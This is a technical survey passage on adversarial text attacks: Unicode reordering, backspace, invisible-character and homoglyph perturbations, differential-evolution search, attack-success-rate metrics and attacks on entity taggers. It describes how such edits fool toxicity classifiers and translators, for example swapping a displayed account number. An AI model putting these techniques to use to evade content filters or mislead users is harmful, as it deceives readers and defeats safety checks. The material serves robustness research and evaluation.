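Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and a line of text may mix them with English. Unicode's Bidirectional Algorithm determines the display order of such a line, and control characters can override it. An attacker can therefore store letters in the wrong order and use these characters to display them in the correct order.

To do this to "Madrid", the attacker stores the letters as M, d, a, r, i, d and puts ten control characters around the swapped pair. One of them, the right-to-left override, makes the software display the pair from right to left. The d comes first in the stored text, so it appears on the right, after the a. The other control characters keep each letter readable in the normal direction and stop the reversal from spreading to the rest of the line. By nesting such swaps, Boucher and colleagues' algorithm can generate 2ⁿ⁻¹ identical-looking versions of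 an n-character text. For the 30 characters of "Real Madrid played beautifully", that is more than 536 million versions.

The model receives the letters in their stored order. In one of the paper's examples, the stored text is "Send money to account" followed by a right-to-left override and "4321". The screen shows account 1234, but the French translation has account 4321.

Fonts don't affect a reordering, but display software does, because programs handle some sequences of control characters differently. Boucher and colleagues wrote their version for Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome. *Imperceptible Perturbations*, the web page for their online tool, reports that this version also displays correctly in Safari and the newer Microsoft Edge.

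### Deletions

Chapter 23 of the Unicode Standard sets aside 65 code points for compatibility with older control codes. A few of them, including backspace, delete and carriage return, can remove or overwrite nearby text. Boucher explains that engineers designed them for teletypes and punched tape, and that they entered the ASCII standard in 1963 and 1965.

The attacker stores "Madrid" as "Madx" followed by a backspace character and "rid". Software that applies the backspace shows "Madrid", but the x remains in the stored text that the model processes. In the paper's example, IBM's classifier for toxic comments rated "You are a coward and a fool" as 96.8% likely to be toxic. With five extra letters, each followed by a backspace, the figure fell to 8.2%.

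Fonts don't change how a backspace works, but many programs don't carry it out. *Bad Characters* describes deletions as generally independent of the platform, whereas *Imperceptible Perturbations* states that they are unlikely to display correctly in any modern browser. They may work in other applications. Most systems also leave out the deleted text when a user copies a passage, so the attacker generally has to send the raw characters straight to the model.

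The case for invisible characters and homoglyphs is stronger. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested both in messages sent over SMS and RCS, a newer messaging standard. The edits survived delivery and looked the same on Android and iOS.

### What one edit means

The size of an edit varies with the class.

| Class | One unit of the perturbation budget | Stored characters added |
|---|---|---|
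| Invisible characters | one inserted character | 1 |
| Homoglyphs | one replaced character | 0 |
| Reorderings | one swap of neighbouring elements | 10 |
| Deletions | one printable character and a backspace | 2 |

With the usual limit of five edits, the 30-character Real Madrid sentence grows to 35 characters with invisible characters, 40 with deletions and 80 with reorderings, but stays at 30 with homoglyphs. Equal budgets therefore don't mean equal changes to the stored text. These budgets are also hard to compare with those of word-substitution attacks, where one edit replaces a whole word. Boucher argues that extra edits have effectively no downside for the attacker, because they don't make the attack more visible. This is convincing for characters that have no glyph, but less so for homoglyphs in a font that draws them slightly differently, since each extra one gives the reader another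 chance to notice.

### How the attack searches for edits

The attacker still has to decide where to put each edit and which character to use. TextFooler and similar attacks begin by ranking the words. Boucher and colleagues instead used differential evolution, a general search method that needs no gradients and so works with black-box access. Like the genetic attack on film reviews, it keeps a population of candidates and improves them over several rounds. Here, a candidate is a list of numbers that specifies the positions and details of the edits. The intended procedure is as follows:

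1. Create 32 candidates at random. Apply each one's edits to the text and score the model's output.
2. For each candidate p, pick three others at random, called a, b and c. Compute a new list of numbers, a + F × (b − c), where F is a setting between 0 and 2 that controls the size of the step.
3. Build a child by taking each number either from the new list or from p. At least one number must come from the new list.
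4. Apply the child's edits to the text and query the model. If the child scores at least as well as p, it replaces p.
5. Stop after at most 10 rounds and return the text with the best candidate's edits.

If the attacker is placing one zero-width space, each candidate is a position in the text. When a is 7, b is 20, c is 14 and F is 0.5, the new position is 7 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 10. The steps are large at first because the candidates are far apart, and they shrink as the candidates gather around good positions.

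The score depends on the attacker's goal. In an untargeted attack on a translator, the score rises with the Levenshtein distance between the new translation and the original, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. In a targeted attack, the search minimizes the distance to the output the attacker wants. An attacker who can see a classifier's probabilities can use them as the score. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same kind of search to lower the correct label's logit in a BERT classifier for fact-checking. The edits often fell on names and main verbs, so the search could find influential words without ranking them first.

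With 32 candidates and 10 rounds, the search needs 32 + 320 = 352 queries, about twice TextFooler's average on film-review sentences. In the original experiments, finding one adversarial input took 18 seconds on average against IBM's toxicity classifier and 432 seconds against the translation model.

Later software applies the same settings differently. TextAttack, a toolkit that collects published attacks, includes a version of this one with 32 and 10 as the defaults. It passes them to SciPy, a scientific computing library, which multiplies the 32 by the number of values in each candidate. If five edits take ten values to describe, the population is 320 and the search may use 3,520 queries, plus any that SciPy uses for a final refinement. Counting queries is therefore a more reliable way to compare the two versions than looking at their settings.

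The search may not matter much against an undefended classifier. Boucher reports that when the researchers made adversarial inputs by hand, the first or second random edit usually worked, particularly if the model had few possible outputs.

### Two apparent errors in the printed pseudocode

The pseudocode in *Bad Characters* differs from this procedure in two places. For a targeted attack, it scores each candidate by its Levenshtein distance to the target, then keeps the candidates with the larger distances. This would push the output away from the target, which is the opposite of what the paper's text describes.

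The pseudocode also gives the new list in step 2 as a + F × (b − b). Since b − b is always zero, the new list is a copy of a, and the position in the example above would stay at 7. The search could still mix numbers from different candidates, but it could never try a number that was missing from the original 32. The procedure selects c but never uses it, which suggests that the second b is a misprint for c. SciPy's documentation gives the usual form of the step, which uses the difference between two separate candidates.

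Both errors reappear in Boucher's thesis. The reversed score, at least, probably did not affect the targeted experiments. These attacks succeeded more often as the budget grew, which would be unlikely if the search were moving away from its target. TextAttack's version minimises the negative of the attack's score, which maximises the score, and it uses SciPy for the step.

### Why invisible characters failed against BERT

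Invisible characters had no effect on the NER and emotion models, although attacks from the other classes succeeded up to 90.2% of the time against the NER model and up to 79.2% against the emotion model. IBM's toxicity classifier was also immune to invisible characters but vulnerable to the other classes. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to handle invisible characters from their training data, or that their tokenizers may ignore them.

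The source code of BERT's tokenizer, which DistilBERT also uses, strongly supports the tokenizer explanation. In Hugging Face's version, a cleaning step deletes control characters and converts every kind of whitespace to an ordinary space before the text is split into tokens. The code defines control characters broadly. In *tokenizers 0.22.2*, a library with a faster version of the same step, the definition covers Unicode's categories for control codes, format characters, unassigned code points and private-use characters. Tabs, line feeds and carriage returns count as whitespace instead.

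All three zero-width characters above are format characters, so the tokenizer deletes them. This includes the zero-width space, which Unicode does not class as a space despite its name. If the tokenizer had converted it to an ordinary space, "Madrid" would have become "Mad rid" and the attack might have worked. Instead, the two halves rejoin, so the model receives the same tokens as for the original text and its output cannot change, however many of these characters the attacker inserts.

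The training-data explanation is unnecessary for these two models. Developers normally use the same tokenizer during and after training, so the models would never have received the zero-width characters and could not have learned to handle them.

The cleaning step also deletes the control characters in reorderings and deletions, but not the letters that those characters were hiding or rearranging:

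| Class | Stored form of "Madrid" | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Mad, zero-width space, rid | Madrid |
| Homoglyphs | M, Cyrillic а, drid | M, Cyrillic а, drid |
| Reorderings | M, d and a in swapped order with ten control characters, rid | Mdarid |
| Deletions | Madx, backspace, rid | Madxrid |

BERT processes reorderings and deletions as ordinary misspellings. "Mdarid" and "Madxrid" contain the same kinds of error as DeepWordBug's "Comptuer" and "Comnputer", but a reader may still see "Madrid". Some of these edits also change the boundaries between words. BERT's tokenizer separates punctuation from letters, so if the attacker inserts an exclamation mark instead of an x, "Madrid" is split into "Mad", "!" and "rid". Swapping the space and the "M" turns "Real Madrid" into "RealM adrid".

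Text cleaning doesn't remove homoglyphs such as Cyrillic letters because they are valid characters. The tokenizer then works through each word from left to right, repeatedly taking the longest piece in its vocabulary. If nothing matches at some point, it replaces the whole word with the unknown token, including any pieces it had already found. A single homoglyph missing from the vocabulary can therefore remove an entire name from the input. If the vocabulary contains the letter, the word breaks into unusual pieces instead.

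The emotion model's tokenizer also lowercases text and strips accents. Stripping accents would undo a swap of e for é, but it doesn't turn a Cyrillic а into a Latin a.

The translation model was vulnerable to invisible characters, possibly again because of its tokenizer. It used the Moses tokenizer, which needs a separate script to remove non-printing characters. The language-processing library MindNLP contains a copy of that script's rule, which deletes the same broad group of characters as BERT's cleaning step. A system that runs the Moses tokenizer without the script would leave the zero-width characters in the text, which fits the translations of "about" and "father".

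BERT's protection is incomplete because the tokenizer deletes characters by category rather than visibility. Variation selectors, for instance, are invisible characters that specify which form of the preceding character to display. Unicode classes them as marks, like accents, so the cleaning step leaves them in place. The emotion model's tokenizer would remove them along with the accents. The NER model's tokenizer preserves case and by default keeps accents, so a variation selector inside "Madrid" should reach its vocabulary lookup and could break up the name.

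## What an attack success rate counts

Many of the film-review results above are accuracies under attack. Researchers also report an attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack meets its goal.

### The two formulas

Let N be the number of test inputs, C the number that the model classifies correctly before the attack, and S the number of those C inputs that the attack flips to a wrong label. Most attacks skip the inputs that the model already gets wrong, which gives:

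- attack success rate = S / C
- accuracy under attack = (C − S) / N

If A is the original accuracy, C / N, then accuracy under attack = A × (1 − attack success rate).

Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack flips 690 of those 920. The success rate is 690 / 920 = 75%. The classifier still gets 230 reviews right, so accuracy under attack is 23%, or 0.92 × 0.25.

Mistakenly counting the 80 original errors as successes would raise the rate from 75% to (690 + 80) / 1,000 = 77%. The difference is small only because the classifier was accurate. If it had labelled only 600 reviews correctly and the attack had flipped the same 75% of them, this mistake would give a rate of (450 + 400) / 1,000 = 85%. Even an attack that changed nothing would score 40% against that classifier.

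TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports a run of DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, on 200 film-review sentences. The classifier got 43 wrong before the attack, which then flipped 128 of the other 157. The success rate was therefore 81.5% (128 of 157), and accuracy under attack was 14.5% (29 of 200). The page then gives averages for "the 157 successful attacks", although 157 is the number of attempts. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines the rate as the percentage of attacks that cause a misclassification or an incorrect output, which leaves unclear whether an input that was already misclassified counts as an attack.

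Accuracy under attack measures how many answers would still be right, but it depends partly on how accurate the model was before the attack. The success rate removes most of that effect, but not all, because a weak classifier may get only the easy texts right, and its predictions on those texts may also be harder to change.

### Changed answers and wrong answers

Some researchers count any changed prediction as a success. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, do this in the untargeted part of BODEGA, their benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Suppose the attack on the 1,000 reviews also tries the 80 that the classifier got wrong, and changes the label of 40. Because there are only two labels, those 40 predictions become correct. The share of changed predictions is 730 / 1,000 = 73%, while accuracy under attack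 rises from 23% to 27%. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that such a change may not help a malicious user, so BODEGA has a second setting limited to non-credible texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Prompted language models also complicate the count because they sometimes refuse to answer. *PivotAttack* (2026) leaves out inputs that made models such as Qwen and Gemma refuse. Suppose a model refuses 120 of the 920 reviews and the attack flips 600 of the other 800. The success rate is 75% without the refusals, 65% if each refusal counts as a failed attack and 78% if each counts as a success. The 78% figure may be the relevant one for an attacker who only wants to keep a complaint out of a company's statistics.

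### Query and time limits

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, ran two older attacks against BERT on sentences from MR, the film-review dataset, and changed only the number of queries allowed per sentence:

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 13.7% | 51.9% | 73.2% |
| TextBugger | 32.6% | 58.9% | 63.3% |

Raising the query limit increased TextFooler's success rate more than fivefold, with the same attack and model. The limit also determined which attack looked stronger, probably because TextFooler considers up to 50 replacements for each word and TextBugger only five edits. TextBugger can therefore try more words within 50 queries, but has fewer options left when the limit is higher.

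A fixed query limit is much tighter for long texts. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allowed TextFooler 100 queries per text against BERT, and the attack succeeded on 47.1% of MR sentences but only 7.1% of IMDB reviews. Ranking the 215 words of an average IMDB review would usually exhaust the limit before TextFooler replaced any of them. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) ran TextFooler against a BERT classifier on IMDB and reported a 100% success rate. The two classifiers differed, but the query limit probably accounts for most of the gap.

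BODEGA has no query limit and records the number of queries instead. Przybyła and colleagues argue that real services differ too much for one limit to suit them all, and that an attacker who knows the training data could build a substitute model and query it without limit.

A time limit also turns unfinished searches into failures, but its effect depends on the hardware and the victim model. Singh and colleagues found that GAversary, their genetic attack, used 92 queries per MR sentence against a convolutional network, compared with 59 for BAE, but finished the test in 66 seconds, compared with 666 for BAE. A query limit could therefore favour BAE in a test where a time limit would favour GAversary. Against BERT, however, GAversary was slightly slower than BAE.

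Slow attacks also lead researchers to test fewer inputs. Morris and colleagues used 100 IMDB reviews instead of 1,000 because some attacks needed more than four days to run on 1,000. If an attack succeeds on 73 of 100 reviews, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 82%, so a lead of a few points over another attack is weak evidence that it is better.

A short attack search can make a defence look better than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a text-retrieval model before and after training on adversarial inputs. The training seemed to reduce the success rate much more when the attack kept 8 versions of the text and ran for up to 128 steps than when it kept 16 versions and ran for up to 512.

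### Limits on the edits

A larger perturbation budget gives the attacker more texts to choose from, so a thorough search can only do better. The search's own settings also affect the success rate. SEP-Attack, Liu and colleagues' method, first makes more changes than its final limit allows and then undoes the least useful ones. With the final limit fixed at 0.15, raising the temporary limit from 0.175 to 0.225 increased its success rate against BERT from 86.7% to 94.2% on Yelp reviews and from 50.2% to 59.6% on news topics.

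Similarity thresholds can have a much larger effect. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) kept TextFooler's search but added a grammar checker and used human judgements to set stricter thresholds for how similar replacement words and edited sentences had to be to the originals. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. TextFooler's reported success rates had been higher than those of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Under the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often, so TextFooler's apparent lead came from looser constraints.

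The thresholds printed in a paper may not be the ones that produced its results. Jin and colleagues report a minimum word similarity of 0.7 for TextFooler, but according to comments in TextAttack's version of the attack, the released code used a looser threshold of 0.5. The comments also describe an error that made the sentence filter stricter than it should have been. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between two sentence vectors in radians, but the released code left out the division by π. As a result, a threshold of 0.5 allowed angles of only up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, instead of 90 degrees.

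An attack's name is therefore not enough to identify what researchers ran. In Morris and colleagues' reruns for TextAttack, a faster version of the genetic attack with stricter language constraints succeeded on 73.0% of IMDB reviews, compared with the 97.0% that Alzantot and colleagues had reported. It changed 4.0% of the words, compared with 14.7% in the original. BAE's success rate against an LSTM rose from 73.2% to 88.8% in the reruns, which Morris and colleagues attribute to the different word vectors in their LSTM.

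### Several candidates for one input

SEP-Attack prepares up to ten edited versions of each text on other models and succeeds if any of them fools the victim. If each of k candidates had an independent probability p of working, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each candidate edit has an independent 20% chance of fooling the model, an attack that tries ten has an 89% chance of finding at least one that works. The actual chance is usually lower, because edits of the same text tend to fail together.

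*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in tests of generative AI systems. One published comparison gave one method 392 tries per goal and the other a single try. Even with a 1% chance of success per try, 392 independent tries would have a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. A larger sample wouldn't make the comparison valid, because the two rates measure different things.

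### Companion measures

Guo and colleagues also tested five attacks that use only the victim model's predicted label. All five had a success rate of 90.7% on MR with 50 queries, because they used the same random procedure to find a first text that BERT misclassified. The attacks then improved that text to different degrees. One left 31.0% of the words changed, while LBA, the new attack, left 14.0%. Researchers therefore report other measures alongside the success rate.

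The most common measure of how much an attack changes a text is the share of words modified, which is the number of changed words divided by the length of the text, averaged over texts. It gives every change the same weight, so replacing "good" with "bad" counts the same as replacing it with "fine". A low percentage can also mean many edits if the text is long. In Fazla and colleagues' tests, successful attacks on news articles averaging 1,972 words changed 4.8% of the words, or about 95 words per article.

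The number of queries measures how much access an attack needs, not how much computation it takes. SEP-Attack's limit of ten queries excludes those it makes to the four models on which it prepares its candidates. Papers also differ in which attacks they include in the average query count; BODEGA, for example, includes failed ones. A paper that counts only successful attacks will usually report a lower average, because failed searches tend to run longest.

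Sentence similarity is usually the cosine between vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, the model that TextFooler uses as a filter. Morris and colleagues note that the encoder's scores had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard test. One vector represents the whole text, so changing a single word has little effect on the score of a long review, even if it reverses the verdict. This may partly explain why LBA's average similarity at the lowest query limit was 0.97 on IMDB but only 0.85 on MR. High scores are also weak evidence that the meaning has survived, so human checks are needed. Human judges found that the edits made by Fazla and colleagues' attack rarely kept the original meaning, yet the attack averaged 0.84 on a different automatic measure of meaning for the task and model that supplied nearly all of the judged texts.

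Researchers count added grammar errors by running a checker such as LanguageTool on the original and edited texts. Morris and colleagues found that half of TextFooler's edited texts had more errors than the originals. This measure can't detect a change of meaning. In their Shakespeare example, changing "summer's" to "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" alters the meaning without adding an error, while changing "compare" to "compares" adds an error but keeps the meaning. For encoding perturbations, a checker that reads the stored characters may also report errors that no reader can see.

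Most of these averages cover only successful attacks, so a change in the success rate alone can change them. In Guo and colleagues' tests on IMDB, TextFooler changed 3.1% of the words with 400 queries and 5.4% with 1,000. The percentage rose because the extra queries let the attack succeed on harder reviews, which needed more changes. Guo and colleagues partly deal with this by excluding attacks with much lower success rates from their comparisons of text quality.

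The paper's own attack, LBA, has a different advantage because it chooses its edits using a weighted sum of the same four measures on which the attacks are compared: similarity, words changed, grammar errors and perplexity (how unlikely the text is according to a language model). LBA's better scores therefore partly reflect what it was built to optimise.

BODEGA combines success and similarity in one score. It multiplies a 1 or 0 for success by two similarity scores, one for meaning and one for characters, and averages the result over all inputs. This avoids the need for a similarity threshold, and Przybyła and colleagues argue that no threshold can guarantee the label stays correct. However, an attack that flips 60% of texts with almost no visible change can get the same score as one that flips every text but has a combined similarity of 0.6, so readers need separate figures for success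 and similarity to tell the two attacks apart.

### What a paper must disclose

For two success rates to be comparable, both papers need to give at least the following:

- the exact victim model, how the researchers chose the inputs, and how many inputs they drew, the model got right, the attack tried and the attack flipped
- whether success means a changed answer or a wrong one, and how refusals and unfinished searches count
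- the perturbation budget and its unit, and the number of candidates per input
- the query limit and which queries count towards it, and any time limit together with the hardware
- every filter, with its threshold and the software that computes it

If two attacks were tested under different settings, researchers have to rerun both under the same conditions to compare them. Tagging tasks also need a rule for which tag errors count, and attacks that aim for a chosen label need a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the available logs lacked enough detail. Publishing the result for every input, including each candidate and the number of queries, would let readers recalculate many of these rates.

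## Attacking an entity tagger and deciding which tag errors count

An untargeted attack on a sentiment classifier either changes the predicted label or fails. An entity tagger may have to tag several names in one sentence, each with its own boundaries and type, so researchers have to decide which wrong tags count as a success. They also have to make sure the annotators' tags, known as gold tags, are still correct after the edit. This is harder than in sentiment analysis because changing one word can create a name, remove one or change its type.

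### When an edit changes the correct tags

Yang, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*, argue that label shift is widespread in attacks on taggers. In their example, an attack changed "Ceremony for the 2000 Sydney Paralympics" to "Tournament for the 2000 soccer Paralympics". The gold tags mark "Sydney" as a place, but "soccer" isn't one. A tagger is therefore correct if it doesn't tag "soccer" as a place, but a test that keeps the old tags counts this as an error.

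Label shift can also happen when the name stays the same. Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, give the example of "Wilson", which refers to a company when the sentence mentions its rackets. If an attacker replaces "rackets" with "guidance", the name refers to a person.

Attacks on sentiment classifiers are designed to preserve the meaning of a text because the label depends on it. For names, preserving meaning is a poor test of whether the tag is still correct. Changing "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" to "Tokyo is the capital of China" makes the sentence false, but the last word is still the name of a country. In *Breaking BERT* (not the 2025 paper of the same name about Twitter messages), Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) use this example to defend replacing names. An edit can also preserve the meaning but change the correct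 tag. "The Italian government" and "Italy's government" mean the same thing, but CoNLL-2003 labels "Italian" as miscellaneous and "Italy" as a location. A filter for sentence similarity would probably accept this edit, although the old tag is now wrong.

Most researchers therefore treat edits to the context separately from edits to the name, and require a new name to have the same type as the old one. Das and Paik (2022), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack*, instead swapped names between types, for instance putting a person's name where a location had been, and kept the original type as the correct answer. F1 fell sharply for all four taggers they tested. Das and Paik conclude that the taggers rely on memorized names and use too little context. However, some of these errors may be label shift. If "London announced a new budget" becomes "Alice announced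 a new budget", most readers would take Alice for a person.

### One edited sentence under four rules

Suppose an attacker changes "left" to "quit" in an invented sentence, giving "Maria Silva quit Real Madrid in June". The correct tags stay the same: Maria Silva is a person, Real Madrid is an organisation, and the other words are not names. A researcher could use any of these rules for success:

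- any tag wrong: at least one token has a different tag from the gold tag
- whole entity wrong: for at least one name, every token has lost its correct type
- type wrong: the tagger finds the exact boundaries of a name but gives it the wrong type
- new entity created: the tagger reports a name among words that belong to no name

The table applies the rules to six possible outputs. Everything not mentioned in a row is correct.

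| Tagger's output | Any tag wrong | Whole entity wrong | Type wrong | New entity created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Real" has I-ORG instead of B-ORG | yes | no | no | no |
| "Silva" is a person, "Maria" is O | yes | no | no | no |
| "Maria" and "Silva" are both O | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Real Madrid" is a location | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Madrid" is a location, "Real" is O | yes | yes | no | no |
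| "June" is a person | yes | no | no | yes |

An attack that produced each output once would have a success rate of 100%, 50%, 17% or 17%, depending on the rule.

The right rule for counting tag errors depends on what the tagger is for. In sanctions screening, finding only "Silva" in "Maria Silva" may prevent a match with a listed person. In redaction, the same output leaves "Maria" visible. Tagging "June" as a person hides nothing, but it could waste a reviewer's time.

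An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per name. If ten sentences contain three names each and an attack causes the tagger to mislabel one name in every sentence, it succeeds on 100% of sentences but 33% of names. Sentences with more names give an attack more chances to succeed.

### SeqAttack's goal function

Simoncini and Spanakis (2021), in *SeqAttack*, extended the TextAttack toolkit so that attacks designed for text classifiers would work on taggers. The search needs a score that shows whether an edit has helped. Let gᵢ be the gold tag of token i, yᵢ the predicted tag, p(gᵢ) the tagger's probability for the gold tag, and E the number of tokens that belong to names. The score is:

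score = (1/E) × Σᵢ s(yᵢ, gᵢ)

where

- s = 0 if gᵢ is O
- s = 1 − p(gᵢ) if gᵢ is not O and the prediction is correct
- s = 1 if gᵢ is not O and the prediction is wrong

Suppose an edit to "Real Madrid played beautifully" leaves "Real" as B-ORG with a probability of 0.7 but changes "Madrid" to B-LOC. "Real" contributes 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and "Madrid" contributes 1, so the score is their average, 1.3 / 2 = 0.65.

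If the tagger also labelled "played" as a person, the score would stay at 0.65, because tokens with the gold tag O contribute nothing. Simoncini and Spanakis justify this by stating that the CoNLL-2003 measures consider only the names in the data. Recall does consider only those names, but F1 also depends on precision, which falls whenever the tagger labels a non-name as a name.

A strict version of the function also ignores switches between B and I within the same type. In one of the paper's examples, changing two numbers in a sentence switched the tag of "Caen" from B-ORG to I-ORG. The tagger still labelled Caen as an organisation, so ignoring the change seems reasonable. But in "Real Madrid Barcelona", the same switch on "Barcelona" would merge two clubs into one entity, and the strict version would ignore that too.

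### What SeqAttack found

Simoncini and Spanakis used the strict version to attack a BERT tagger on 256 test sentences from CoNLL-2003. They chose sentences in which the tagger got at most 10% of the names wrong, and allowed each attack 512 queries and 120 seconds per sentence. An attack succeeded if it made the tagger get at least one name wrong.

Besides DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, the attacks tested included CLARE, which uses a masked language model to replace and insert words, and SCPN, which paraphrases the whole sentence.

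| Attack | May it edit names? | Success rate | Tokens changed | Names wrong per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, up to 5 character edits | yes | 78% | 24% | 64% |
| BERT-Attack | no | 44% | 22% | 20% |
| CLARE | only by inserting words | 37% | 70% | 56% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 30 character edits | no | 30% | 21% | 23% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 5 character edits | no | 27% | 18% | 24% |
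| SCPN | may drop some names | 18% | 66% | 58% |

Misspelling was the most effective attack when it could change names, but weaker than BERT-Attack otherwise. Raising the limit from 5 to 30 character edits added only three percentage points, so being able to change names mattered far more than the number of edits. But even five edits can turn "Caen" into any other four-letter word. Simoncini and Spanakis report no human check of whether the misspelled names were still recognisable, so the 78% may include some label shift.

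To protect the gold tags, the adapted versions of BERT-Attack and CLARE could not replace a name or use one as a replacement, so they would reject "Amsterdam" as a substitute for an ordinary word. CLARE tagged every inserted word O and corrected the B and I tags if the insertion split a name. These rules would prevent the "soccer" error but not the "Wilson" one.

Under BERT-Attack, recall was 88% and F1 was 79%, which implies a precision of about 72%. The tagger returned about 122 names for every 100 in the data. Some of the extra names may be fragments of real ones, but the attack probably also created new names, which the goal function did not reward and the success rate did not count.

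### Replacing words around a name

Dirkson and colleagues made a separate adversarial sentence for each name. They adapted TextFooler's ranking by summing each context word's importance over all the tokens in the name. They then replaced context words with synonyms, much as TextFooler does, but left other names alone. The similarity thresholds were 0.5 for words and 0.8 for sentences. The search continued until every token in the name was wrong or no words remained to replace. A change from an I tag to a B tag of the same entity type did not count as an error.

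The test of BERT used 500 CoNLL-2003 sentences and included only names that BERT had originally labelled correctly. The attack made 36.3% of these names wholly wrong and another 51.0% partly wrong, meaning that at least half of the name's tokens were wrong, but not all. Of the wholly wrong names, BERT missed 47.4% and gave 52.6% the wrong type. The attack's success rate is therefore about 87% if partial errors count, 36% if the whole name must be wrong, and 19% if the name must also get another type.

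These proportions depend on which entity types a dataset labels. On a dataset that labels only diseases, all the full errors were missed names, because the dataset had no other type. On W-NUT 2017, which has six types and contains unusual names from online discussions, 61.3% of the full errors were missed names.

For some uses, a partial error can be worse than finding no entity. In one of the paper's examples, changing "bought" to "purchased" in "The Republic of China bought flowers" made the tagger label only "China" as a location. The Republic of China is Taiwan, so the tagged name refers to a different country.

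On both CoNLL-2003 and W-NUT 2017, replacing one word was enough for the attack in over 75% of cases. The most influential words were often verbs and were usually within two positions of the name, though in lists a word more than 20 positions away could affect the tag. BERT was also sensitive to rare synonyms, such as "salubrious" for "healthy".

Some replacements were poor. The candidate synonyms for "surfed" in "surfed the Internet" included "paddled". In "to vie for top UN post", the attack replaced "vie" with "existence", a translation of the French word *vie*. Two judges rated the grammar of CoNLL-2003 sentences on a five-point scale. One judge's average rating fell from 3.51 to 3.05, and the other's fell from 4.34 to 3.68. They did not judge whether the tags were still correct.

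Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing which context words to replace, including grammatical links to the name, gradients and random choice. They replaced the words with dictionary synonyms or suggestions from a masked language model, so that the old tags would be more likely to still apply. Changing five words per sentence lowered a BERT tagger's F1 by 10% to 20%. Random choice was among the most damaging methods, though it also reduced sentence similarity more. This gives weak support to the paper's main idea of targeting the most informative words. Dirkson and colleagues found a much larger benefit from choosing words carefully. Without the importance ranking, their rate of full errors fell from 37.3% to 9.5%.

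The masked model's suggestions lowered F1 much more than dictionary synonyms did, though text similarity was slightly lower. The suggestions may have been harder for the tagger, but label shift would produce the same pattern. A masked model picks words that fit the context, so it can replace "rackets" with "guidance" even if "Wilson" then no longer refers to a company. Chen and colleagues measured only F1 and text similarity, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

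### Replacing the name

When Dirkson and colleagues replaced names instead of context words, the attack succeeded on 97.5% of names in CoNLL-2003, 89.5% in W-NUT 2017, and more than 99% in two biomedical datasets. Each replacement had the same type as the original, so the gold tags should have remained valid. On CoNLL-2003, 78.8% of the errors were wrong types and 21.3% were missed names. The share of type errors was larger than in the context attack. The judges found no significant loss of grammar.

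The attack behind BERT's 97.5% figure drew up to 50 random replacements for each name and succeeded if any of them caused an error. If each replacement had an independent 7% chance of causing one, 50 tries would succeed 97% of the time. A tagger could therefore recognise more than nine in ten new names and still do this badly in the test. Some successful replacements were the same name written differently, such as "NEW YORK" for "New York".

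Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, made one replacement for each name and did not search for the most damaging one in each sentence. They worked with OntoNotes, a larger dataset that has more entity types than CoNLL-2003. To replace "Beijing", the method:

1. links the name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database
2. looks up the entry's class, "big city"
3. picks another member of that class, such as Bari

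For people, it combines random first, middle and last names. Lin and colleagues checked the classes by hand and removed incorrect links. Matching such narrow classes keeps the gold tags correct more reliably than matching only the broad type. Under Dirkson and colleagues' looser rule, "Tavildara", a village in Tajikistan, could replace "U.S.".

RockNER also edits the context. It hides up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs and fills the gaps with words that BERT ranks between 100th and 200th, which should be unusual but still grammatical. From several versions, it keeps one that hurts the weakest tagger in the study. The best tagger, based on RoBERTa, had these scores:

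| Edits | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 92.4% |
| Context only | 87.2% |
| Names only | 63.4% |
| Both | 58.5% |

The two kinds of edit caused errors on almost entirely different names. Lin and colleagues conclude that taggers tend to memorise names instead of inferring them from context. The training data supports this, since it contained 76% of the words in the original names of countries, cities and states but only 17% of those in the replacements. However, Lin and colleagues discarded any replacement that the tested taggers recognised when it appeared on its own. The fall from 92.4% to 63.4% therefore reflects difficult new names and probably overstates the effect of ordinary ones.

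Most of the additional errors involved the type. The share of names with the correct boundaries but the wrong type rose from 4.5% to 14.3%, while the share that the tagger missed rose from 7.1% to 10.8%. The largest increase was in confusion between two kinds of place. OntoNotes separates countries, cities and states from other locations, such as mountain ranges, whereas CoNLL-2003 has a single location type, so this mistake would not count there. Other errors are debatable. In one sentence, the tagger returned the organisation "Jim Henson Company" instead of the facility "Jim Henson Company Lot", a near miss that receives no credit under F1.

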